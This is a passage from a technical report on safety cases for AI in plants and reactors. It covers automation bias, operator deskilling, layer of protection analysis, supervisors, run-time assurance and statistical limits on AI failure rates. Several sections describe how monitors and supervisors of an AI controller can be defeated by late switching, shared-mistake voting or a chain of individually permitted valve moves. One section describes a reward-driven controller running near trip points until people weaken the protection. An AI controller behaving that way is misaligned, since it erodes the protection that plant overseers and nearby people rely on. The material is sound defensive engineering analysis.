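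Doctors can also fail to benefit from a good adviser. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 physicians and found that those given access to a language model did not perform significantly better than those using conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians using conventional resources. The physicians with access may have rejected good advice, as the operator does with the leak report, or they may have asked the model the wrong questions.

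### Does the operator's own skill fade?

The operator needs enough skill to catch the alarm filter's errors and to handle a full alarm flood when the filter is out of service. Bye doubts that operators who have only monitored a plant have enough skill, and has the same doubt about reviewers who have never written a text.

The best-known evidence that a human operator may not be an adequate safeguard comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to mark polyps on the screen. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others, and the researchers compared only examinations without it, from about three months before its introduction and three months after. The doctors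 found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4 per cent of the 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4 per cent of the 648 after.

The study was observational, and the patients in the two periods differed somewhat in age and sex, but the decline remained after adjusting for both. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may only have changed their habits. The result is the same for a patient examined without AI, but at a plant, a changed habit is probably easier to reverse with practice than a lost skill.

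A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss among 13 doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before the AI was introduced and 27.2 per cent after it was removed. The seven inexperienced doctors' detection rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent while they had the AI, but after its removal their rate did not differ significantly from the starting rate.

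The Norwegian design is stronger because the researchers planned it in advance and each doctor served as his or her own comparison. It doesn't settle the question, because three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and the margin of error for the experienced group is wide enough to include a modest decline. The Polish study also counted adenomas, while the Norwegian one counted larger polyps. Skill loss is a plausible hazard that a plant should monitor, but the evidence doesn't support a fixed penalty in a fault tree.

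### From hospitals to control rooms

The miss rate in a plant could be higher than in these studies. A radiologist given a wrong suggestion can still see the whole image, but an operator whose filter has hidden an alarm has lost part of the evidence. Participants in the experiments also had many chances to become suspicious, because the advice was wrong in 30 per cent of the later mammograms and half of the flawed group's written cases. An operator whose filter has been right for two years has had few such chances.

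In other respects, control room operators are better placed than the participants in these experiments to catch bad advice. They usually work in crews, follow written procedures and practise emergencies in simulators. They are also responsible for a real plant, while the participants in most of the experiments knew that no patient depended on their answer.

Reactor operators' training could work against them, though. The three regulators point out that operators learn to trust their panel indications, which are reliable and predictable. They can memorise the logic circuits and notice when one misbehaves. Because of this training, they may trust an AI display in the same way without being able to tell when it is wrong.

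For these reasons an analyst can't copy 55 or 80 per cent from mammography into a fault tree for a chemical plant. The direction of the effect is more likely to carry over than its size, because it appears with images and text, and among beginners and trained staff. A safety case that assumes operators will catch nine in ten AI errors needs evidence from that plant's own operators.

### Can human reliability analysis supply the number?

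Human reliability analysis (HRA) estimates how often people fail at a task, so that analysts can include human error in a fault tree alongside failures of pumps and valves. Bye expects most modern HRA methods to remain usable because they start from the person's role rather than the technology. He also suspects that AI may not introduce human failure modes beyond those of ordinary automation.

Operators were accepting wrong indications and ignoring right ones long before AI, so these failures are not new. Their probabilities are harder to estimate. Human reliability analysis (HRA) adjusts a basic error rate for performance shaping factors, which are conditions such as time pressure or a poor display that make errors more or less likely. Ringstad and colleagues treat an AI that helps operators during an alarm flood as one of these factors. But a single adjustment can't represent both the benefit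 of correct advice and the harm of wrong advice, so the fault tree needs a separate branch for each, with its own human error rate.

An older HRA method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), has formulas that could help with the second branch. Swain and Guttmann published it for the NRC in 1983. Among other things, it estimates how likely one person is to fail after another has already failed on a related task. If N is the second person's error rate when working independently, the estimates are:

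- low dependence: (1 + 19N) / 20
- moderate dependence: (1 + 6N) / 7
- high dependence: (1 + N) / 2

Swain and Guttmann's equations for low, moderate and high dependence estimate how likely a second person is to err when the first has erred. For an operator with an independent error rate of 10 per cent, they give about 15, 23 and 55 per cent. Swain and Guttmann developed the equations for human tasks, so treating the AI as the first person is an extrapolation.

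The mammography results allow a rough comparison. If N is taken to be the very experienced radiologists' error rate with correct suggestions (17.7 per cent), high dependence implies that they would miss 59 per cent of the wrong suggestions. They missed 54.5 per cent. For the inexperienced radiologists, the predicted rate is 60 per cent and the observed rate was 80 per cent. High dependence therefore looks like a sensible starting assumption for an experienced crew but an optimistic one for beginners.

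A plant with a training simulator can measure how often crews act on wrong advice by planting some, much as it can test document reviewers by adding errors. If crews missed 3 of 30 errors, the true miss rate could be from about 2 to 27 per cent, so a few training days are too few to establish a rate of 10 per cent. Crews in a simulator also expect trouble, which probably makes them more alert than they would be on an ordinary night shift.

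The trainers also have to decide what to count. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of breast imaging, records automation bias only when the doctor's answer matches the AI's incorrect suggestion. This is a good definition for studying the bias, but a plant should count every harmful action, because an operator who rejects the wrong diagnosis can still lose the tank by closing the wrong valve.

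### Which remedies work?

The most dependable remedy for the alarm filter is to limit what it can hide. Engineers can list the vital alarms, such as low level in the cooling-water tank, and use conventional logic to send them straight to the main screen. The filter then ranks only the other alarms, so it can't suppress any on the list. Engineers can test this direct route like any other alarm circuit. The filter could still hide a vital alarm that was left off the list.

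A wrong diagnosis requires a different check. The three regulators mention alternate instruments as one way reactor operators recognise a faulty indication. In the example, the tank gauge and flow meters need a connection to the panel that bypasses the filter. The eye-tracking results suggest that having a gauge available is not enough, so a procedure could require the operator to read the tank level aloud before restarting any pump, which would take a few seconds.

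Some experimental evidence supports showing users how uncertain an AI's advice is. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors, the same proportion as in the trial in Pakistan. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. This group scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

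The ratings came from three language models of different families, so the physicians were in effect getting a second opinion. The result is weak evidence about an AI that displays its own confidence, which may be high when it is wrong. In a plant, three models that read the same faulty sensor could all produce a green light. The trial also tested the general accuracy figure and the case ratings together, so their separate effects are unknown.

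Asking operators for their own judgement before showing them the AI's should make them less likely to defer to it. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to record a provisional finding before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. This didn't slow the radiologists, but an operator facing 200 alarms may be unable to make a provisional diagnosis. The method seems better suited to slow disturbances and to simulator training, where it also gives operators practice at diagnosing without help.

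Training is the remedy organisations choose most readily, but the trial of physicians in Pakistan suggests that they shouldn't rely on it. The physicians' 20 hours of training did not prevent a large drop, although the drop might have been larger without it, as the trial had no untrained group. The three regulators recommend training operators specifically to identify the AI's failures, take over from it and restore it afterwards. For the alarm filter, operators could practise with real examples of alarms that it ranked wrongly. The regulators also suggest keeping minimum qualifications for jobs that AI assists.

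Dratsch proposes in an article from the Radiological Society of North America that users should feel accountable for their own decisions. This could backfire, because experts may find it less risky to agree with an AI than to defend overruling it, as Allan Tucker of Brunel University told Science Media Centre Spain. A plant that wants operators to challenge the filter would have to protect those who do so in good faith and turn out to be wrong.

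Larwood and colleagues suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance. An operator who accepts every diagnosis for six months may be working with an excellent filter or may have stopped checking. Inserting a few wrong diagnoses during simulator sessions would show whether the operator still checks. Bye suggests mixing good and bad advice at random to keep operators active, but admits that the idea may be too wild. In a running plant, each deliberate error would create the hazard that the operator is supposed to catch.

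### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law also relies on human oversight as a safeguard. Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

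The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the operation of critical infrastructure, such as the supply of electricity, gas or water. The list could therefore cover an alarm filter in a power station but might not cover the same filter in a chemical plant.

These duties were originally due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law.

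Bye asks when human oversight can count as fulfilled, and whether it is possible without human insight. Article 14 sets no maximum for the share of errors that an overseer may miss, so a power station could document all the abilities the article lists and still have no miss rate for its fault tree. Ringstad and colleagues add that the Act's concept of risk centres on threats to societal and human values, which fits poorly with major accident analysis.

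## What has to be shown when an AI controls a process behind an independent safety system?

When an AI controls a process directly, the safety case can rest on a separate conventional protection system instead of an operator's checks. Bye, citing R. Winther, asks whether people can use AI safely even if the AI itself is not safe.

The analyst has to show how often the AI will place demands on the safety system, that the system can handle every demand the AI can create, and that the AI can't weaken it.

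### A learned controller in a chemical plant

A controller of this kind has run at ENEOS Materials' chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, since 2022. The plant purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, in a distillation column whose liquid level has to stay steady to maintain product quality. Conventional control couldn't keep the level steady while also making good use of waste heat, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. A reinforcement-learning AI from the automation company Yokogawa now adjusts both valves.

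Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article that Yokogawa sponsored, describes how the companies gave an AI control of a column at the plant in stages. They trained the model on a simulator built from plant data. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. The AI then controlled the column directly for 35 days in January and February 2022, without a manual takeover. Engineers limited its commands with fixed rules and kept the existing alarms and interlocks (automatic blocks on dangerous actions) active. Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials says the AI has now run for more than four years without model-related problems.

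Yokogawa (2023), in a joint press release with ENEOS Materials, reports that the AI coped with swings of about 40°C in outdoor temperature and cut steam use by 40 per cent compared with manual control. It also claims that the same model stayed in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown. But Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes a new version that started up in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns. Whether the model was replaced matters because experience with one version is weak evidence about the next.

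All of these accounts come from the vendor or its customer, and none records how often the AI has pushed the column towards an automatic shutdown, which is the number an analyst most needs.

Such cases are still uncommon. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning is rarely used in real-world industrial process control because of strict safety and stability requirements, and *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) attributes this to a lack of certification.

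### Layer of protection analysis

In the process industries, engineers often use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to work out how reliable the protection has to be. The analyst pairs one initiating event, such as a controller that overfills a tank, with one consequence, such as a fire, and then applies the formula from the pressure vessel example (accident frequency = demand rate × PFD), multiplying by one PFD for each independent safeguard.

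Suppose an AI holds the level of a solvent tank by moving its inlet and outlet valves. If the tank becomes 90 per cent full, a separate level switch closes a separate shut-off valve. This trip has a PFD of 0.01. If the AI causes a dangerous rise once in ten years, the expected frequency of an overflow is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001 a year. If it causes one every year, the expected frequency rises to 0.01 a year, or one overflow every 100 years instead of every 1,000, although the trip is unchanged. To restore the original frequency, the company needs a trip with a PFD of 0.001.

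Other faults can also overfill the tank. If the company's target is at most 0.001 overflows a year and the AI alone causes that many, an outlet pump that fails once in ten years doubles the total to 0.002. An analyst who compares each cause with the target separately would approve both.

An operator who responds to an alarm can count as another layer. *Control systems*, guidance from the UK's Health and Safety Executive, gives a typical failure probability of 0.1 per demand for operator action, and 0.01 at best. If the operator fails at the typical rate and the safety system has a failure probability of 0.01, one dangerous rise a year leads to 1 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001, overflows a year. The alarm must not depend on the AI's level gauge, and the operator must feel free to act. At Yokkaichi, operators phoned a colleague several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI,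 because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. Such a call can use up the time the analysis allows for the response.

Tank overfill is a familiar subject for LOPA in the UK. After the Buncefield fuel depot incident, investigators recommended a high-integrity system to prevent overfilling, according to HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*. The later guidance *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* has an appendix on LOPA for an overflowing tank. An engineer can use much of this work for an AI-controlled tank, since only the initiating event is new.

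### When the formula misleads

The formula overstates the danger when demands are frequent. If technicians test the trip once a year, a PFD of 0.01 means the trip breaks about once in 50 years. With 20 demands a year, the formula gives one overflow every five years. But a broken trip can allow only one overflow before someone repairs it, so overflows from this cause can't happen more than about once in 50 years. HSE therefore uses failures per hour for high-demand protection like this.

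A more serious error is to assume that the trip can handle every demand. Suppose the level switch is set at 90 per cent, and the switch and shut-off valve together take three minutes to stop the flow. In past disturbances, the level rose by 2 percentage points a minute, so it peaked at 96 per cent. The AI, however, can fully open two inlets and close the outlet at once, which no operator ever did. The level then rises by 4 points a minute, and the tank overflows even though every part of the trip works.

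For this kind of demand, the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 1. If the AI causes one demand a year and one in ten is of this kind, the expected frequency is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.11 overflows a year, which is one every nine years instead of one every 100. The remedy is to design the trip for the fastest rise that the pipes and valves physically allow. In this tank, the switch would have to act at 88 per cent or lower, with some margin for measurement error.

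This also makes it easier to list the AI's failure modes. The tank has only a few valves, each with a limited range and speed, so the analyst can assume the worst combination of valve positions at the worst time. The analyst doesn't have to list every reason why a neural network might open an inlet, which nobody can do. The list of failure modes grows quickly if the AI can also start pumps, change recipes or send commands to other units, which is another reason to confine it.

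### How low a demand rate can the analyst claim?

Under the first edition of IEC 61511-1 (IEC, 2003), analysts may not assume that an ordinary control system has a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure in 11 years. The 2016 edition keeps this limit, and most companies round it to 0.1 failures a year in a LOPA, as Ed Marszal of the safety consultancy Kenexis explains in a podcast.

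IEC 61508 has a similar rule. Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System* summarises when a company can treat a control system as not safety-related. The company has to assume a dangerous failure rate above 10⁻⁵ per hour, show that the system achieves the assumed rate, identify all reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes, and keep the control system separate from the protection system.

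The limit is 10⁻⁵ because the lowest safety integrity level, SIL 1, begins there for continuous functions. A company that claims a lower rate is claiming SIL 1 performance, so it has to design, test and maintain the controller to that standard. Marszal considers the limit pessimistic for an ordinary control loop, since it implies ten dangerous failures a year in a plant with 100 loops. But he accepts it, partly because staff often change control loops without a formal review.

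A dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour is the best an analyst may assume, but it could easily be optimistic for an AI and has to be supported by evidence. If "no model-related problems" at Yokkaichi means that the AI caused no dangerous failure in four years, this supports a rate below about 0.75 a year with 95 per cent confidence. Supporting 10⁻⁵ per hour in the same way would take about 34 years without a failure. Both figures assume the same model and similar conditions throughout. Several identical plants could accumulate the hours faster, but simulated hours count only to the extent that the simulator matches the plant.

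An analyst with four good years of data should therefore enter about one demand a year in the LOPA, not 0.1. This is the tenfold increase in the solvent tank example, and the company has to improve the protection to compensate for it. The plant can then count the actual demands, along with less serious events such as high-level alarms, which give an earlier warning that the assumption is wrong because they are more frequent.

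Improving the AI beyond the limit brings no benefit in the LOPA. A model that overfills the tank once in 100 years is still counted as overfilling it once in 11 years, unless the company builds the whole controller to SIL 1. A trained model would then have to meet requirements that engineers wrote for traceable software.

The AI could still be an improvement on the operators it replaces. A crew that adjusts the valves every 15 minutes makes about 35,000 adjustments a year, so one dangerous mistake in 35,000 would also cause one demand a year. The plant's trip records from before the AI would show whether the operators did cause that many.

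### Backup, limits and voting

Designers can reduce the number of demands by adding conventional functions around the AI. In their slides on the draft of ISO/IEC TR 5469, Egawa and Mariani present three patterns:

- Backup: a conventional function takes over when a detector finds unsafe conditions. It may perform worse than the AI, and it may simply do nothing if that is safe. In the tank, it could be a standard controller that closes the inlet as the level rises.
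- Supervision: a supervisor function restricts the AI to a safe subset of actions, which engineers define in advance or the function calculates during operation. In the tank, it could cap the inlet opening at 60 per cent.
- Redundancy: several models calculate an output, and a voter or aggregator combines the results. Egawa and Mariani reserve this for cases in which neither of the other patterns is possible.

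Run-time assurance is a stricter version of the backup pattern. A simple monitor checks whether the process is still in a region from which a verified controller can recover it, and hands control to that controller before the process leaves the region. The AI can be arbitrarily complex, because the safety argument depends on the monitor and the verified controller.

*A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) describes an example from earlier research in which a supervisory layer accepts the learned controller's action only if it meets safety and stability conditions, and otherwise uses a fallback controller. The stability condition uses a Lyapunov function, which measures how far the process is from its target and must keep decreasing. For the tank, it could be the square of the difference between the actual and desired levels.

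Another option is to correct the AI's action instead of rejecting it. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* proposes a safety layer that does this with a second neural network, whose mathematical form makes a better action easy to calculate. The layer works with any learned controller, but part of the safety claim then depends on the second network, which is also learned.

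Designers can also keep the AI from controlling the valves directly. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes a hierarchy in which proven controllers keep the process stable while the learned agent optimises for economic goals. For the tank, the AI would choose a level between 40 and 70 per cent, and a conventional controller would hold it. This works only where a conventional controller is good enough, which was not the case at Yokkaichi.

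### When these arrangements fail

Backup, supervision and run-time assurance all require someone to know where the safe region ends. For the level in a tank, the limit is the rim. For a reactor in which temperature, concentration and catalyst age interact, engineers may know only the conditions they have already tried. If they set the limits too wide, the supervisor lets dangerous commands through, but if they restrict the AI to conditions already tried, it can do little that the operators didn't do before. The same survey concludes that guaranteeing hard constraints in reinforcement learning still needs significant research.

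Voting doesn't require known limits, but the models can share a mistake, for instance because they all trained on the same faulty simulator. Kenexis makes a similar point about conventional control systems, where a standby computer running the same program does not count as redundancy. Voting can also fail when most of the models are right. Suppose a tank's level is rising, and one model wants to open the outlet, a second wants to close the inlet, and a third misses the rise and wants no change. A voter that takes the middle value for each valve leaves both valves where they are, so the tank keeps filling.

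A monitor can also switch too late. Suppose the trip now acts at 88 per cent. The monitor checks the level once a minute, and the fallback controller needs two minutes to stop a rise. At the worst rate of 4 points a minute, the level can climb 12 points in the three minutes after it passes the switching point, so the monitor has to switch at 76 per cent or lower. If engineers assume 2 points a minute, they will set the switching point at 82 per cent, and a fast rise will reach the trip before the fallback controller can stop it. The trip then prevents the overflow, but the monitor has failed to prevent a demand on the trip. A lower switching point is safer but causes more unnecessary handovers.

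The handover can itself be dangerous. Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025), in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, used STPA to list ways a transfer between a machine and a person can go wrong. For example, the machine may ask for help too late, or stop watching the process before the person has fully taken over. They cite a 2010 incident at the US plant Arkansas Nuclear One, where an incomplete switch of the control rods from automatic to manual control let the reactor's power rise rapidly within about 40 seconds. No AI was involved, but the same thing could happen when a monitor switches to a conventional controller that starts from the wrong valve positions.

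ENEOS Materials staff say they can simply stop the AI and go back to normal operation. But the company chose this column because conventional control fell short there, so normal operation probably means adjusting the column by hand every 15 minutes. After four years with the AI, the crew needs regular practice to do this well.

A sequence of permitted actions can be harmful even if the limits are right and the monitor is fast. For example, a supervisor might allow any valve movement of up to 5 percentage points a minute. The AI could then open a tank's inlet valve by 5 points and close its outlet valve by 5 points every minute. Each command would pass the check, but after six minutes the valves would be 60 points further apart than at the start. To catch this, the supervisor would have to predict the tank's level as well as check the size of each step.

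Other hazardous combinations involve more than one tank. If the AI runs two tanks that drain into the same emergency vessel, each tank may be safe when its level is high, but the vessel may be too small to hold the contents of both at once. IEC requires designers to identify process states that are safe individually but hazardous together, and gives overloaded emergency storage as an example. A voter gives little protection here if the models produce the same plan, and a backup function that monitors only one tank won't detect the problem.

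These arrangements therefore earn limited credit. Unless the company builds the monitor and fallback controller to IEC 61511 or IEC 61508, they count as an ordinary control system, for which IEC allows a risk reduction factor of less than 10 as a protection layer. If run-time assurance doesn't share the AI's faults, it could then reduce demands on the trip from one a year to slightly more than 0.1 a year, but the trip is still necessary.

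### Testing the independence of the protection

The LOPA multiplication is valid only if whatever makes the AI overfill the tank doesn't also disable the trip. IEC requires analysts to assess dependent failures between the control system and the protection layers, and HSE's guidance covers shared components, utilities, wiring routes, maintenance procedures and personnel. For the tank, the main checks are:

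| Shared item | How the trip could fail together with the AI | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | The level gauge sticks at 60 per cent, so the AI keeps filling and the trip doesn't react. | The trip has its own switch, preferably of a different type, and still acts when a technician freezes the AI's gauge. |
| Actuators | The AI's inlet valve jams open, and the trip tries to close the same valve. | The trip closes a separate valve. |
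| Power | A power cut freezes the AI's valves and disables the trip. | The shut-off valve closes by itself when it loses electricity or compressed air. |
| Network | Faulty traffic from the AI's computer blocks or changes a signal to the trip. | The trip works with the network cable unplugged, and the AI can read its data but not write to it. |
| Maintenance staff | One technician makes the same calibration error on the AI's gauge and the trip's switch. | Different people do the two jobs, or a second person checks the trip. |
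| Set points | The AI, or someone who follows its advice, raises the trip point from 88 to 95 per cent. | The AI can't change, bypass or reset the trip, and people need formal approval to do so. |

IEC lets the two systems exchange operating information if this doesn't compromise the protection. They may also share a sensor or valve whose failure would both cause a demand and affect the trip, but only if an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. For example, if a shared gauge sticks once in 20 years and always causes an overflow when it does, this cause alone produces 0.05 overflows a year, 50 times the target of 0.001. The trip's PFD of 0.01 doesn't reduce this figure, because the stuck gauge that causes the demand also disables the trip.

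Two physically separate systems can still depend on the same assumption. If engineers use one simulator to train the AI, choose the monitor's switching point and set the trip point, and the simulator understates how fast the tank fills, all three will be wrong in the same direction. An engineer can guard against this by calculating the trip point by hand from the pipe sizes and pump capacity. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC similarly recommend using the simplest possible technology alongside an AI, because analysts can understand its failures.

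Trip set points need continued attention after installation. A reinforcement-learning controller rewarded for recovering heat may run the level close to the trip point if nothing in the reward discourages it. The trip then acts more often, production suffers, and a manager may ask for a higher trip point. If the plant agrees, the AI's behaviour will have led to weaker protection even though the AI has no access to the trip. The plant should treat every request to raise or bypass a trip as a change to the hazard analysis, and review how the AI has been running the process before approving the request.

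## Can an AI perform the safety function, or operate when nobody can intervene in time?

Conventional safety devices, such as the level switch that detects a full tank, cannot guard against every hazard. None can recognise a child stepping out from between parked cars. If an AI has to recognise the child and brake, it is an AI safety function. If the car has no driver, the AI also operates autonomously. When nothing else can prevent the accident, its frequency depends directly on how often the AI fails.

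Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several cities with nobody able to intervene in time, and the best-studied fleet injures fewer people per mile than human drivers do. The nuclear, aviation and rail industries have so far been much more reluctant to give learned models comparable roles. One reason is that a taxi fleet can drive tens of millions of miles and count its crashes, but a nuclear operator can't measure the failure rate of a reactor's shutdown system by waiting for failures.

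### Can anyone measure an AI's failure probability?

In 2024, the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) wrote that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component". They added that testing alone can't give significant assurance, because most AI systems are too complex to test adequately.

Taken literally, the first statement goes too far. A tester can put an upper limit on the failure probability of any device, without knowing how it works, by calling on it many times and counting the failures. If the device fails on a share p of demands, the chance that it gets through n independent demands without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent confidence limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent, since a device any worse than that would probably have failed during the test. For small p, the solution is

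p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A claim of less than one failure in 10,000 demands therefore takes about 30,000 demands without a failure. If the device fails once during the test, the 3 becomes 4.7.

| PFD to stay below | Band this reaches | Demands needed with no failure | Demands needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | SIL 1 | 30 | 47 |
| 0.01 | SIL 2 | 300 | 470 |
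| 0.001 | SIL 3 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 0.0001 | SIL 4 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

The numbers cover only the probability of failure, and a SIL also includes requirements for how engineers develop the system. For the classifier in the robot cell, which had to miss fewer than one person in 1,000, the table gives the 3,000 staged entries mentioned earlier. A limit of one in 10,000 would take 30,000 entries. At five minutes each, they would take 2,500 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. Continuous functions are much harder to test. After T hours without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/T, so showing a rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour takes 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years on one machine.

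Such a test also rejects many good systems. An AI whose true failure probability is half the limit has only a 22 per cent chance of passing without a failure. To have a 75 per cent chance of passing, its failure probability must be about a tenth of the limit.

### What breaks the bound

The formula depends on conditions that Zhao (2026) sets out for conventional safety software in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*. The test demands must be drawn independently from the operational profile, the mix of demands the system will meet in use. The system must stay the same throughout, and someone must correctly judge whether each response was a failure. All of these conditions are harder to meet with an AI.

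An AI model's probability of failure depends most on the mix of demands it receives, so a supplier cannot give a single figure for it on a data sheet. Zhao cites a study in which the language model GPT-4o scored 90.9 per cent on one reading test and 55.2 per cent on another. If nine in ten of a user's questions resemble the first test and the rest resemble the second, the model fails on about one question in eight. With the proportions reversed, it fails on about two in five.

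Suppose that in one of every 1,000 forgotten stops in the robot cell, the technician is lying flat on the floor, and that the classifier misses half of these people. This alone gives a failure probability of 0.0005, five times the limit of one in 10,000. The classifier can still pass all 30,000 staged entries if nobody lies down in any of them. Staging another 30,000 without anyone lying down would lower the calculated upper bound on the failure probability but would not make it more accurate.

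Tests provide less evidence when they are not independent. If a tester takes 100 images from each of 300 staged entries, the 30,000 images may amount to little more than 300 independent demands. The limit is then close to 1 per cent, rather than the 0.01 per cent that 30,000 independent demands would give.

Mistakes in judging the outcomes have a similar effect. If reviewers miss half of all failures at random, the limit doubles to 6/n. The effect is worse if they miss the same cases as the AI. For example, reviewers who see only the camera's images will mark the cell "clear" when someone kneels behind the parts table, just as the classifier does.

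Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that retraining makes earlier proofs about a model obsolete, so it sets the count back to zero. If a developer retrains after each failed test, and ten successive versions all have a failure probability exactly at the limit, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one of them passes by luck. The assessor therefore needs to know how many versions failed before the one being assessed.

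Rare events are hard to test even if the AI never changes. If technicians forget the stop button once a year, 30,000 real demands take 30,000 years, so the company has to stage or simulate them. It can also use importance sampling, in which testers try the failure-prone cases more often than they occur and then scale the results back to the real frequency. Suppose one forgotten stop in 100 involves crouching, and the classifier misses 2 of 1,000 staged crouches. Crouching then adds an estimated 0.01 × 0.002, or 0.00002, to the failure probability. Random sampling would have needed about 100,000 entries to include 1,000 crouches. But if crouching is actually involved in one forgotten stop in 20, it adds five times as much to the failure probability, and the test would not reveal the mistake.

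Finding and fixing an AI's mistakes is no substitute for this kind of test, because a developer may correct many errors and make the AI hardly any safer. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

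The regulators' concern about complexity is justified, even though the formula contains only the number of demands. Unlike a valve, a large neural network can fail on an input that lies between two it handled correctly, so the claim depends entirely on how well the test demands match the real ones.

### A failure target for a neural network

Later work has narrowed the regulators' claim. The clearest example is *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), which includes a neural network in an aircraft fault tree. The network detects No Entry signs during taxi so that the system can warn the crew. The pilots are still responsible for watching for signs, and the analysis rates a missing warning as minor. The fault tree allows the network and its supporting software to miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations.

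No image classifier comes close to that on single images, but the system doesn't rely on a single image. It examines 12 images on the way to a sign and confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. If the network misses the sign in 10 per cent of images, and the misses are independent, the system fails to confirm the sign in about 5 of 100,000 approaches, a quarter of the rate the target allows. The highest miss rate that still meets the target is about 12.4 per cent per image.

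Misses on the same approach may not be independent. Suppose low sun shines into the camera on one approach in 100, and the network then misses the sign in 80 per cent of images. On all other approaches it misses the sign in 9.3 per cent of images, so the average is still 10 per cent. But in low sun the system almost always fails to confirm the sign, so it fails on about one approach in 100. This is roughly 50 times the target, even though the network meets its requirement for single images.

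Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent and uses the calculation only to set requirements, which engineers would have to verify on realistic image sequences. Checking the target directly would take 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign, according to the 3/n formula. This is feasible in a good simulator, and perhaps with recordings from an airline's fleet.

Other work leaves the same gap between defining a failure probability and demonstrating one. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) mentions several studies that use a model's test results to support a reliability claim for the whole system, but treats how to handle their uncertainties as an open question. Zhao proposes a research programme for language models and says nobody has yet validated it as a whole.

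The *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), by the UK regulator's consultants Adelard, leaves the frequency of failure out of its risk table because it may be hard to determine, especially for inputs unlike the training data. The table instead rates a failure by how much it would affect safety functions and whether a conventional monitor or a person would notice it. A failure with a significant effect is medium risk if it is detectable and high risk if the output is plausible but wrong.

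The 2024 statement is therefore too broad, but its practical conclusion holds. Engineers can define an AI's failure probability, derive a target for it and, in favourable conditions, establish an upper bound on it. None of these works demonstrates such a bound for an AI in a working nuclear safety function.

### What happens when there is no driver

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, starts with a hazard analysis and risk assessment that makes the human contribution explicit. The analyst considers each malfunction in each driving situation and gives it three ratings:

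- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability) and describes how often the driving situation occurs.
- Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and describes whether the driver or others at risk can avoid the harm. At C1, at least 99 per cent of them can, and at C3 fewer than 90 per cent can.

The ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. If no rating is zero, a sum of 7 means ASIL A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

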